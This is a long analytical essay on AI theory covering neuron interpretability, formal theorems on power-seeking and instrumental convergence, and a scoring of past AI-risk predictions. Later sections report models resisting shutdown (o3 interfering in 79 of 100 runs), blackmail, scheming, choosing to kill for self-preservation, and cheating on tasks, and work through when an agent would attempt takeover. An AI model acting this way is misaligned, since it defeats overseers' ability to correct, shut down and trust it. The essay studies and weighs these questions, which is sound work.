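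In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Cammarata's colleagues tested whether people can use descriptions of neurons to make predictions. AI agents studied neurons in another Qwen model and described them in words. Given a description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the test was easier because the comparison passages were random text. A better test was to write new text that would make the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions made this possible, which would be unlikely if they were wrong. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are mixed.

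They also switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activity in most of the model's neurons at each step, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons describe a model's activity as compactly as sparse autoencoders do.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, applied the same 2.9% allowance to 23 models. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Nobody can follow that many neurons for every token, even if each one has a clear function.

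Other researchers doubt Cammarata's main claim. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the claim.

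Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the channel that carries information from layer to layer, where there is more need to save space, but not in the neurons. She thinks interference everywhere would cause too much noise.

The geometry behind superposition is correct, but as with the theorem about gambles, people can accept the mathematics and still disagree about whether real systems work that way. This dispute will be harder to settle than the one over model size, because researchers agree on how to measure a loss but not on what counts as one concept.

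### What the successful predictions were about

A worst-case limit has to hold for every dataset a network might be given, including randomly labelled photographs, so it can't be better than the worst dataset allows. Engineers rarely meet that dataset. The more successful theorists asked what usually happens when people train networks in the ordinary way on the data they actually have. They also predicted quantities that anyone with the same network could measure, such as its loss, its largest curvature and the best step size. Their predictions weren't always right, but they could be tested, which is how Hoffmann's team showed in 2022 that the 2020 advice on model size was wrong.

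Whether theorists derived a prediction from first principles seems to have mattered less. They derived the rules for step size and the value 2 ÷ η but fitted the scaling laws to data, and developers have probably relied on the scaling laws most. But a derivation shows more than a fit does about where a formula should stop working. Nobody could have deduced from Kaplan's line alone that it would bend when engineers changed how they trained their models.

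Average loss is less useful for judging whether an AI system is safe. If two models were identical except that one sabotaged its user's work in one conversation out of a million, their average losses would be almost the same. An engineer with an accurate forecast of the loss still couldn't tell which model she was about to train. To rule out the sabotage, she would need a guarantee about the worst case, and the classical guarantees for large networks were too loose to rule out anything.

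## What arguments for power-seeking AI assume and imply

The claim that capable AI agents would tend to seek power began as a verbal argument, and researchers have since turned parts of it into theorems. It is the best-developed theory of how advanced agents would behave, so it is a good one to examine as a scientific prediction.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", or tendencies they show unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Such systems would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, keep themselves from harm and acquire resources. Bostrom (2012) generalized the idea, arguing that some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

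*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) points out that Bostrom infers what agents will do from what would be useful to them. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. So the weak form of instrumental convergence means only that power is useful for many goals, while the strong form means that capable agents will seek enough power to disempower people.

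Arguments for catastrophe need the strong form of instrumental convergence. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out one such argument with six premises: (1) powerful AI agents become affordable to build; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) agents with the right goals are much harder to build than agents that merely look attractive to use; (4) some of the agents with the wrong goals seek power over people; (5) this grows until humanity has lost control entirely; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. People usually defend the third and fourth premises by appealing to instrumental convergence.

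### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the weak form. They define an agent's power in a situation as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals.

Suppose a robot comes to a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down for good. If it goes right, it can choose one of three rooms and must then stay there. Each of the four outcomes has a random value between 0 and 1, and the robot cares only about where it ends up. Going left is worth 1/2 on average, while going right is worth 3/4 on average because the robot can pick the best of the three rooms. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so going right is better for three-quarters of goals.

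The proof swaps values, so it doesn't require them to be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first row below is a goal that favours shutdown, and each other row swaps the value of shutdown with the value of one room.

| | Shutdown | Room A | Room B | Room C | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original goal | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Left |
| Swap with A | 6 | 10 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| Swap with B | 3 | 6 | 10 | 1 | Right |
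| Swap with C | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 | Right |

Every goal that favours shutdown has three partners like these that favour going right, and no two shutdown-favouring goals share a partner. Turner and colleagues proved only that at least as many versions of a goal favour the larger set of outcomes as favour the smaller one. The three-to-one ratio comes from a later theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022).

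The original theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and an agent that always makes the best choice. Above all, it counts every rearrangement of a goal equally. In a footnote, Turner and colleagues say that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify good goals. For example, if training added 0.5 to the value the robot places on shutdown, going left would be the better choice for 73% of goals instead of 25%. But Turner and colleagues warn that goals without bad incentives may be hard to specify.

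Even when goals are drawn evenly, the option with more power isn't always better for most of them. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example where one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is the better choice for only a third of goals. This can happen because power measures how well an agent does on average across goals, rather than how many goals an option is better for.

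The theorem also doesn't cover taking resources from people. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to do this, but said they did not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

### Agents that aren't optimal

Real agents don't always make the best choice, so Turner and Tadepalli replaced the assumption that they do with a weaker one. They assumed that people can redirect an agent from one outcome to several others by changing its settings, such as its goal. Suppose the player in the video game Pac-Man can run into a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. For every setting that sends the player to the ghost, two others send the player to fruit.

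This condition is so broad that it also covers an agent that picks an outcome at random, since it would avoid the ghost two times out of three. But an agent that survives by chance wouldn't make an effort to survive. The theorem shows which outcomes are more common across settings, and it takes a further argument to show that an agent would overcome obstacles to reach them.

Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to produce agents that people can redirect more easily. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an older method called DQN never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards can't redirect it to a sword elsewhere. A method that explores more of the game can learn to fetch the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that AI agents will similarly start to seek power in the real world once they become capable of it.

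### Goals shaped by training

Training also shapes an agent's goals, so they aren't drawn from all possible goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered only the goals that would lead to the behaviour learned in training. These goals agree about familiar situations but can attach any values to unfamiliar ones. Suppose such an agent faces a new situation, from which it can reach *n* states that it could keep returning to. Krakovna and Kramar proved that, if the agent is far-sighted enough, at least

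*n* ÷ (*n* + 1)

of these goals favour avoiding shutdown. That is 75% with three such states and 99% with 99.

Arguments for power-seeking AI assume that the agent learns a goal, that all goals that fit its training are equally likely, and that the agent can't return from the new situation to any familiar state. The second assumption implies that training has no influence on how the agent values unfamiliar things. Brown and Young's maze experiment suggests that it does, since their model implied that agents also come to value objects similar to the ones they were trained on. An agent that learned to accept shutdown in a thousand situations might similarly accept it in the next one. It might also learn the wrong lesson, like a mouse that learns to head for the corner instead of the cheese.

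Turner came to think that his early work on power-seeking was misleading. In a 2023 note on his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he called it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected to how it treated reward, because developers use reward to adjust a network's weights, and the trained system need not end up pursuing reward. He thought his later work with Tadepalli treated this more realistically.

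### When power predicts what an agent will do

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the weak form. He measures an agent's power by the range of gambles over final outcomes that it can bring about. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and has random goals, meaning that swapping the values of any two outcomes gives an equally likely goal.

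Tarsney proves that when one choice keeps open everything another does and more, such an agent is more likely than not to take it. If the choice widens the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had died. But most real choices open some options and close others.

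Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. A veto lets an agent rule out one, leaving the other nine equally likely, while a boost lets it raise the chance of one to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

| Agent's goals | Expected utility with a veto | Expected utility with a boost |
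|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent prefers the veto if its goals are easy to satisfy and the boost if they are hard to satisfy, so someone who knows nothing about its goals can't tell which it will choose.

The theory predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is attractive for nearly every goal, but the agent also has to consider what it might lose by seeking it. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation with people at 0.6. It should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60%. If it values cooperation at 0.95, its chance must be above 95%.

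Tarsney expects the theory to be much less informative in a world where many agents hold one another in check. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which agents do this, so the weak form gives them little reason to change their minds.

It is also unclear whether gaining power means taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they accept whatever any one of them suggests. Each has absolute power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. If the friends want different toppings and won't give way, one person's power partly reduces another's.

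Other philosophers question particular parts of the weak form. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that agents with random desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping their desires. In an online comment, Gallow says such agents would be biased towards power because more plans begin with a choice that opens up options, but biased against it because those plans leave more to chance. He says he has no idea which bias would be stronger. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the bias towards keeping desires, arguing that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals.

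### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad argues that neither informal arguments nor theorems establish the strong form. He agrees that developers will probably fail to give AI systems exactly the right goals. But a system's goals can be wrong without leading to catastrophe, for example if it cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. A system would cause a catastrophe only if it cared so little about people, or so much about something else, that disempowering humanity seemed worth it.

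Thorstad thinks known failures are much milder and often involve very simple systems. One agent, for example, put a bucket over its head so it would see fewer unwatered tomatoes. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The refusal counts against the old worry that a machine would take an instruction such as "cure cancer" literally, but it is weak evidence about a system's goals, for the same reason that a chatbot's friendliness is.

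One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues is that avoiding shutdown matters mainly if an agent is already doing something terrible. An agent that wants to save whales can also save more of them if it stays switched on.

The result also depends on how someone divides up the outcomes. Thorstad replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If turning left leads the robot to nine dream states, and turning right still leads to three rooms, left is the better choice for 75% of goals. One could reply that a sensible agent would treat the dream states as much the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want, and the original result relied on that number.

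A defender can answer that the outcomes open to a running agent differ more from one another than ways of counting sheep do. That seems right, but measuring the difference requires some idea of what the agent cares about. Physicists had similar trouble with naturalness.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that rearranged goals may never have been likely. In his example, he could help an old lady across the street, or he could rob, blackmail or murder her. If we rearrange the values he places on these four outcomes, three-quarters of the versions favour a crime, but that doesn't mean he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal.

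*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) avoids this objection with an argument that doesn't depend on random goals. The argument concerns a system that has acquired broad goals of its own and expects its supervisors to penalize bad behaviour. It behaves well during training, so it earns high rewards, which reinforce the goals that led it to seek them. Once it notices that training is over, it seeks power more directly. If this is right, training could make dangerous goals more common than they would be if goals were drawn uniformly at random. But a system that shared its developers' aims would also earn high rewards, so the argument needs a reason to think that training will produce one with different aims.

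Tarsney argues that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. This is a good reason for precautions, but it doesn't show that the chance is that high. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who are sympathetic to worries about convergence, accept that AI systems might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. They compare such systems to a state that seeks power but doesn't destroy all its rivals, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people abroad.

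### Must a capable agent maximize expected utility?

Tarsney's results apply only to agents that maximize expected utility. The usual defence of that assumption relies on *coherence theorems*, which connect consistent choices with expected utility. As Tarsney describes Yudkowsky's version, agents that don't maximize expected utility can suffer sure losses, like the trader who pays to swap fruits in a circle. Training would penalize such losses and so remove the choices that cause them. Tarsney is sceptical and cites critical work by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales.

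The theorem about gambles assumes that an agent can rank any two options. But an agent can avoid sure losses without doing so. Suppose it prefers a boat to the same boat with a torn sail, but has no preference between a piano and either boat. It might swap the good boat for the piano, then the piano for the torn boat, and end up worse off. It can prevent this, still without ranking the piano against the boats, by refusing anything worse than something it has already given up.

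A defender can reply that after giving up the boat, this agent acts as though it considers the piano at least as good. But that doesn't determine which it would choose at the start. This matters for power-seeking because an agent might have no preference between shutting down today and shutting down next week. It would then have no reason to give anything up to gain the extra week.

The claim that training removes exploitable choices is also an assumption. Training penalizes these choices only if the agent encounters situations where they cause a loss. An agent might learn to avoid bad trades with money but still make inconsistent choices about its own survival, because those choices may rarely come up in training.

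### What researchers could measure

The argument from useful power to human disempowerment has five steps, and researchers have proved only one of them, for simple models.

| Step | Status | Observable |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping options open is best for most goals | Proved for simple models that count goals evenly | The share of goals that favour it, which a computer can calculate for a small environment |
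| Capable agents act as if they maximized expected utility | Assumed, with limited support from the maze experiment | How consistent an agent's choices are |
| In new situations, trained agents' goals favour power about as often as evenly drawn goals would | Assumed | How often separately trained agents avoid shutdown in a new environment |
| Agents would take power from others | Conjectured | How much others lose when an agent gains |
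| They would take enough to disempower humanity | Assumed | None that is safe to measure directly; a substitute is how much harm an agent accepts for power in small tests |

Krakovna and Kramar's formula could provide a risky prediction about the third step. Researchers could train many agents in the same way from different starting weights, then put them in a new environment where each agent can shut down or go to a room, and vary the number of rooms. If the assumptions hold, at least 50% of the agents should avoid shutdown when there is one room, 75% when there are three and 90% when there are nine. If agents mostly carry over what they learned in training, the number of rooms should make little difference.

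Researchers could also build Dreamland. The counting argument implies that most agents would enter it and stay there if it were large enough. If the agents treated it just like shutdown, no matter how many dream states it had, the argument would have failed for agents simple enough that it should apply to them.

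## Predictions about AI agents scored against what happened

We can already check some predictions that people made years ago about real AI systems. The score depends largely on which predictions we choose. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel lists dramatic forecasts by Yudkowsky that went wrong. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology, which builds machines atom by atom, would arrive by 2010 and would probably wipe out humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel says he cherry-picked these examples and thinks a full review would make Yudkowsky look better.

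It is fairer to choose a few documents first and then score their main predictions, whoever made them. The documents here are a debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky that began in 2008, two of Yudkowsky's 2021 conversations with Ngo, and a 2023 essay by Barnett. They aren't a random sample, since people still read them partly because of how the predictions turned out. Yudkowsky also made more of the predictions than anyone else. A prediction earns more credit if it was early and specific, and if people with rival views expected something different.

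### The debate of 2008

From 2008 to 2013, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to leave the rest of the world behind within weeks or hours. Hanson thought many AI projects would speed up together, along with the economy around them. About 15 years after the debate began, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* searched some 700 pages of it for claims that events had since tested. For each claim, the post judged whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

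Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts about the world by hand. Hanson found it promising and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge, but Yudkowsky thought it contained no knowledge of the real world. Today's language models work without it. Yudkowsky also expected AI to arrive before brain emulations, which are computer copies of scanned human brains, while Hanson thought emulations were slightly more likely to come first. Both said they were very uncertain about the timing, so Yudkowsky's second prediction counts only slightly in his favor.

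Hanson predicted more accurately than Yudkowsky how much AI projects would learn from one another. Yudkowsky saw researchers at conferences proposing incompatible designs and concluded that an improvement to one AI would rarely help another. Hanson knew that most technologies begin in many varieties and then converge, so he expected AI designs to do the same. Most leading models now share one basic design, the transformer, and improvements to it can help with text, speech and images.

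Yudkowsky also expected algorithms to matter much more than computing power. He roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a person's. But between 2012 and 2020 developers doubled the computation in their largest training runs about every six months, a 65,000-fold increase. In 2021 Ngo pointed to an OpenAI estimate that algorithms had become 44 times more efficient in seven years. Yudkowsky replied that doing the same task more efficiently often matters less than switching to algorithms that do different things. Algorithms have contributed more to progress since then, so Hanson's lead on this question has narrowed. Still, every leading developer uses far more computing power than Yudkowsky thought necessary.

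The scores depend partly on who assigns them. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* calls Hanson the clear winner on whether AIs could easily exchange what they had learned, because engineers can reuse parts of one network in another. Some commenters gave that point to Yudkowsky, since developers mostly train new models from scratch. The post leaves open whether AI would need human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person without studying human games, but GPT-4 learned from much of what people have written.

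Overall, the post puts Hanson slightly ahead. It suggests that he did better because he relied on economic ideas that had already predicted successfully, while Yudkowsky relied on his own interpretation of human evolution. That fits the advice to vet abstractions before using them, but a handful of claims from one debate is weak evidence for a general rule.

The post also shows why it is better to score predictions from documents than from memory. In 2021 Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson that people can design cars even though their brains have no "Car Design Cortex", which hinted that one simple system could learn many skills. GPT-3 later seemed to bear this out. The post's author searched the debate for "car" and "cortex" but couldn't find the argument.

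### Self-driving cars, chatbots and science

In 2021, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had predicted, in about 2008–2015, what AI would be able to do before it reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any such predictions and said his model of the future mostly didn't produce them.

Yudkowsky made a bolder prediction that year. According to *3rd discussion*, Ngo's notes on one of their conversations, he expected AGI "to kill everyone before self-driving cars are commercialized". That was wrong. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the driverless taxi company Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. By the end of October, it operated in 15 American cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at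 $126 billion*). Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could now hail a ride.

Waymo's cars still stop for remote human assistance about four times per 100 rides, by Hubbard's count. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in three months, but a service can be commercial without being profitable. Yudkowsky didn't say what would count, and a defender of the prediction would have to argue that he meant something other than a service like Waymo's, such as driverless cars that people own.

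The prediction combined views about how soon AGI would come and how slowly regulators and large companies would let new technology spread. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about how AGI would behave.

Yudkowsky's view of regulation was a better guide to what happened with chatbots. He said he wouldn't be surprised if online companions held impressively humanlike conversations, because companies could release them without anyone's approval. Such companions now exist. In another conversation he insisted that saying something wouldn't surprise you is different from admitting you can imagine it, so the remark committed him to something. But it was weaker than a forecast, since he would not have been wrong if chatbots had stayed clumsy.

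He was more doubtful about science. In the transcript by Ngo and Yudkowsky, he says GPT-3 was evidence that AI was advancing faster than he had expected. He still didn't believe developers could reach human-level performance just by enlarging it to 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, about 1,700 times its actual size. He was pretty sure GPT-4 would not write reasonable science papers that were correct. He thought the same was largely true of GPT-5, which he imagined as GPT-3 with more layers and training.

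Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can now contribute to research of the highest quality. This doesn't clearly refute Yudkowsky, because he was talking about a larger GPT-3, and developers had also started rewarding models for correct reasoning during training. He also said that if people used such "shallow" systems to do science within five years, he would suspect that the shallow things they had learned had added up to deep thought. Without an independent measure of depth, no scientific success by AI could count against that explanation.

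Ngo looked for a better test and asked whether a future GPT might do reasonably well in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky said a system could do this by paraphrasing arguments from the internet without being able to do science. Good reviews from a journal wouldn't convince him either, because he distrusted reviewers. He recalled that three MIT students had already fooled scientific journals with a program that generated nonsense.

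Ngo and Yudkowsky came closer to a prediction when Ngo suggested that AI would master mathematics, as it had Go, with shallow methods. Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was probably shallower than science, and said he would be astonished if matching the best human mathematicians proved harder than developing nanotechnology. So far the order is as he expected, but Ngo expected it too, so it doesn't favor either view.

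Yudkowsky's most useful prediction is still untested. He doubted that anyone could get an AI to build a new biological or nanoscale system and use it to make two strawberries identical at the cellular level, without the world ending. If an AI does this and people survive, he will have been wrong.

### Did anyone expect AI to misunderstand people?

In one of Yudkowsky's early stories, a man asks a genie to get his mother away from a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. Modern chatbots rarely make that kind of mistake. Barnett concludes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that Yudkowsky and his colleagues should now expect AI to be easier to make safe.

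Barnett agrees that they always expected a superintelligence to understand people and always thought it would be hard to make one care about them. But he says they also expected it to be hard to write down a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. Developers can now get something close to that function by asking GPT-4 which outcomes are good. Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of, and that the difficulty was in shaping what it wanted.

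The written record partly supports both Barnett's account and Yudkowsky's. In a 2017 talk, Soares described Mickey Mouse telling a magic broom to fill a cauldron. The broom flooded the room, and Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. He said the first difficulty was that Mickey had left out other things he cared about, which fits Barnett's account. But the same year, Soares's institute warned in a research agenda that an AI able to work out what people intend must still be built to pursue it, which fits Yudkowsky's. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky wrote that English sentences such as "make people happy" can't describe the values of a safe AI. He also wrote that testing can't guarantee that an AI has acquired the right values. Developers now guide models with English sentences all the time, so his remark about English looks weaker than his warning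 about testing.

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky, still expects it to be harder to give an AI good goals than to give it understanding. He argued that training will correct an AI's false beliefs about chemistry because they lead to mistakes in chemistry, but an AI can be an excellent chemist while caring nothing for people. A critic answered that developers can include as many examples of good and bad behaviour in training as they like, and training will then penalise bad behaviour just as it penalises mistakes.

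They disagree much less about timing. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues admitted that neither of them had expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at general science. That mistake matters because developers have had years to work with systems that understand instructions but can't take over the world.

In 2023, Barnett himself didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or at similar tasks. He was mostly right that they would know what people meant.

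| Prediction | Made | How specific | Did rivals expect it? | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc won't lead to capable AI (Yudkowsky) | 2008 | One named project | No | Right |
| AI will come before brain emulations (Yudkowsky) | 2008 | An order, without dates | Hanson leaned the other way | Right so far |
| AI designs will converge and share improvements (Hanson) | 2008 | A direction | No | Right |
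| Algorithms matter much more than computing power (Yudkowsky) | 2008–2013 | A direction | No | Mostly wrong |
| AGI will kill everyone before self-driving cars are commercial (Yudkowsky) | 2021 | An order, but "commercial" was undefined | Few did | Wrong |
| Humanlike chatbots would be no surprise (Yudkowsky) | 2021 | Allowed, not forecast | Many did | They exist |
| An enlarged GPT-3 won't write correct science papers (Yudkowsky) | 2021 | A task and a type of model | Ngo had doubts too | Not tested as stated |
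| AI will master mathematics before nanotechnology (Yudkowsky) | 2021 | An order | Ngo did | Right so far |
| AI won't take simple requests disastrously literally (Barnett) | 2023 | A kind of task, without a rate | Partly | Mostly right |

These predictions are about which methods would work and what AI would be able to do or understand. None is about what a capable agent would want, which is what Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about most.

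### Instances and rates

Barnett and colleagues quote six cases that Yudkowsky and Soares offer as evidence about AI systems' drives. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people and schemed in tests. In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic wrote, several models chose to kill someone to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks, Grok praised Hitler, ChatGPT began flattering users after an update, and some chatbots drove users to delusion or suicide.

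These cases prove that the behaviour can happen, but we can't judge how common it is from a list of the worst examples. The security company Gray Swan measured rates of cheating in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), which covers 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
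| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

AI risk theorists were right that systems would keep gaming their objectives. But their arguments didn't imply a rate, so both 0.8% and 62.8% would have been consistent with them. The two Google models differ almost eightfold, which suggests that the details of training matter a lot. An engineer would learn more from a theory that predicted this difference than from one that predicted only that some cheating would occur.

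The tracker also provides little evidence that cheating increases with ability. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models in the world, and it cheated least. Optimists would expect this if developers are learning to control their models. The result also fits Bostrom's prediction that systems too weak to turn on people would behave well.

Resistance to shutdown is a better test, because many sceptics thought AI would have no such tendency. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that OpenAI's model o3 interfered with its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7 of 100. Omohundro had predicted in 2008 that AI systems would protect themselves unless someone counteracted the tendency. The experiment fits that description well and is evidence against the sceptics' view.

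The resistance to shutdown is weaker evidence that o3 valued its own survival. A model that developers have rewarded for finishing tasks may treat a shutdown as another obstacle, either because it reasons that it can't finish after being switched off or because it has learned to get past obstacles. Instrumental convergence describes the first explanation, while careless training could produce the second. A single sentence removed most of the resistance, so its cause was not very strong.

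### Wrong goals or muddle

Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a system that steadily pursues the wrong goal. Random mistakes can also do harm, but they don't consistently serve a goal. We can't tell which kind of failure we are seeing from a rate alone. Suppose a model cheats in 62.8% of runs spread evenly over 25 scenarios. It might cheat every time in about 16 scenarios and never in the others, or in roughly five runs out of eight in every scenario. Cheating every time in particular scenarios would suggest a stable preference or habit, while cheating only some of the time in the same scenario would look more like random error.

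*The Hot Mess of AI*, which separates models' consistent errors from their inconsistent ones, found that errors became less consistent the longer models reasoned and acted. The effect of size varied between experiments, but in several of them the larger models' errors were less consistent than the smaller models'. This is further evidence against the steady pursuit of wrong goals, at least in today's models. But the paper measures the share of errors that are consistent more than how capable models are when they err consistently. A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares could also say that current models lose track of their goals on long tasks, and that developers are working hard to fix this. Better planning would make a system pursue its goals more consistently, whether they are good or bad. The defender could make this claim testable by naming the level of ability at which inconsistency should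 start to fall.

### Alien or human drives

Yudkowsky and Soares think their six cases fit what they would expect if AI systems had alien drives that mostly, but not entirely, overlap with being helpful. Barnett and colleagues think the same cases look human, because people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was human too. They add that such behaviour is rare, since millions of people use chatbots every day in situations that never came up in training and almost never catch one plotting to kill everyone.

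Earlier, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett had considered whether GPT-4 was only pretending to be ethical. He found it more plausible that its good behaviour carries over to new situations much as a person's would.

The argument matters because Yudkowsky and Soares favour making people more intelligent. Barnett and colleagues reason that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AI systems that are morally similar to humans. But people differ in character and can restrain one another, whereas a company may run millions of copies of one model. If that model has a human failing, every copy has it, and they may all show it in the same situation.

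The six cases barely help us choose between the two theories. Their likelihood ratio is close to 1, because neither theory would have ruled out much before anyone saw the cases. The "human-like" theory rules out very little, since people have done almost every bad thing a chatbot could do in a conversation. The "alien" theory rules out little more if alien drives can produce mostly helpful behaviour. Developers also train language models on human writing, so a model with alien drives would probably still misbehave in ways people have written about.

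Yudkowsky and Soares also cite as evidence that models behave very strangely when given bizarre inputs designed to confuse them. Barnett and colleagues dismiss this because they see no reason to think a superintelligence would work in surroundings full of such inputs. They may be right, but if strange behaviour on these inputs doesn't count against the theory of human-like drives, its defenders need to say behaviour on which inputs would.

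The theories would make different predictions if their defenders were more specific. Researchers could pay programmers to attempt Gray Swan's tasks under the same rules and pressures as the models. If people cheated in about 5% of attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash would be cheating the way people do but at a very different rate, and defenders of human-like drives would have to explain the difference. Researchers could also give models and people choices that people have hardly ever written about, and compare their answers. Human-like drives should lead models to choose much as people do, while alien drives should produce differences that persist when the wording changes. If the models' choices changed with the wording, neither theory would have predicted them.

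## How to choose a comparison class for AI theory

A record of past predictions helps us judge a new one only if we know which past predictions to count. Suppose the plumber's leak theories prove right in 40% of old houses but in only 10% of houses with plastic pipes. Her next customer has an old house with plastic pipes, and she sees the water meter move, which is 30 times as likely if there is a leak as if there isn't. The chance of a leak is then 95% if she starts from her record with old houses, but 77% if she starts from her record with plastic pipes. It would be better to use only her record with old houses that have plastic pipes, but she may have worked in just two of them, which is too few to give a reliable rate.

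Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a comparison class the *reference class problem*. Every case belongs to many groups with different base rates, and nothing in the case itself determines which group to use. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this affects every major account of probability, not only the one that defines probability as a frequency. Someone who makes thousands of predictions can check which grouping works best on average. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem in this way but can't solve it for an individual case. If so, they can't solve it for superintelligence, which is an individual case.

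### One argument in four groups

The argument that capable AI agents would seek power could be placed in several comparison classes. It starts from a simple principle, as arguments in physics often do. It depends on the assumptions that some process has optimized the agent, as biologists assume about animals, and that the agent pursues its goals, as economists assume about people. It is also a warning of disaster, like many past alarms about technology.

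| Compared with | Encouraging cases | Discouraging cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Astronomers found Neptune within 1° of the predicted place | Nobody has found Vulcan or the superpartners |
| Evolutionary biology | Fig wasps' share of sons moved the wrong way in only 2 of 33 data sets | Exact predictions about foraging failed in 23 of 26 studies |
| Economics | Both stable systems for assigning doctors lasted, and four of six unstable ones didn't | Social scientists beat three simple methods on only 1 of 12 subjects |
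| Alarms about technology | Asbestos causes lung disease, as doctors warned | Saccharin turned out not to cause cancer in people |

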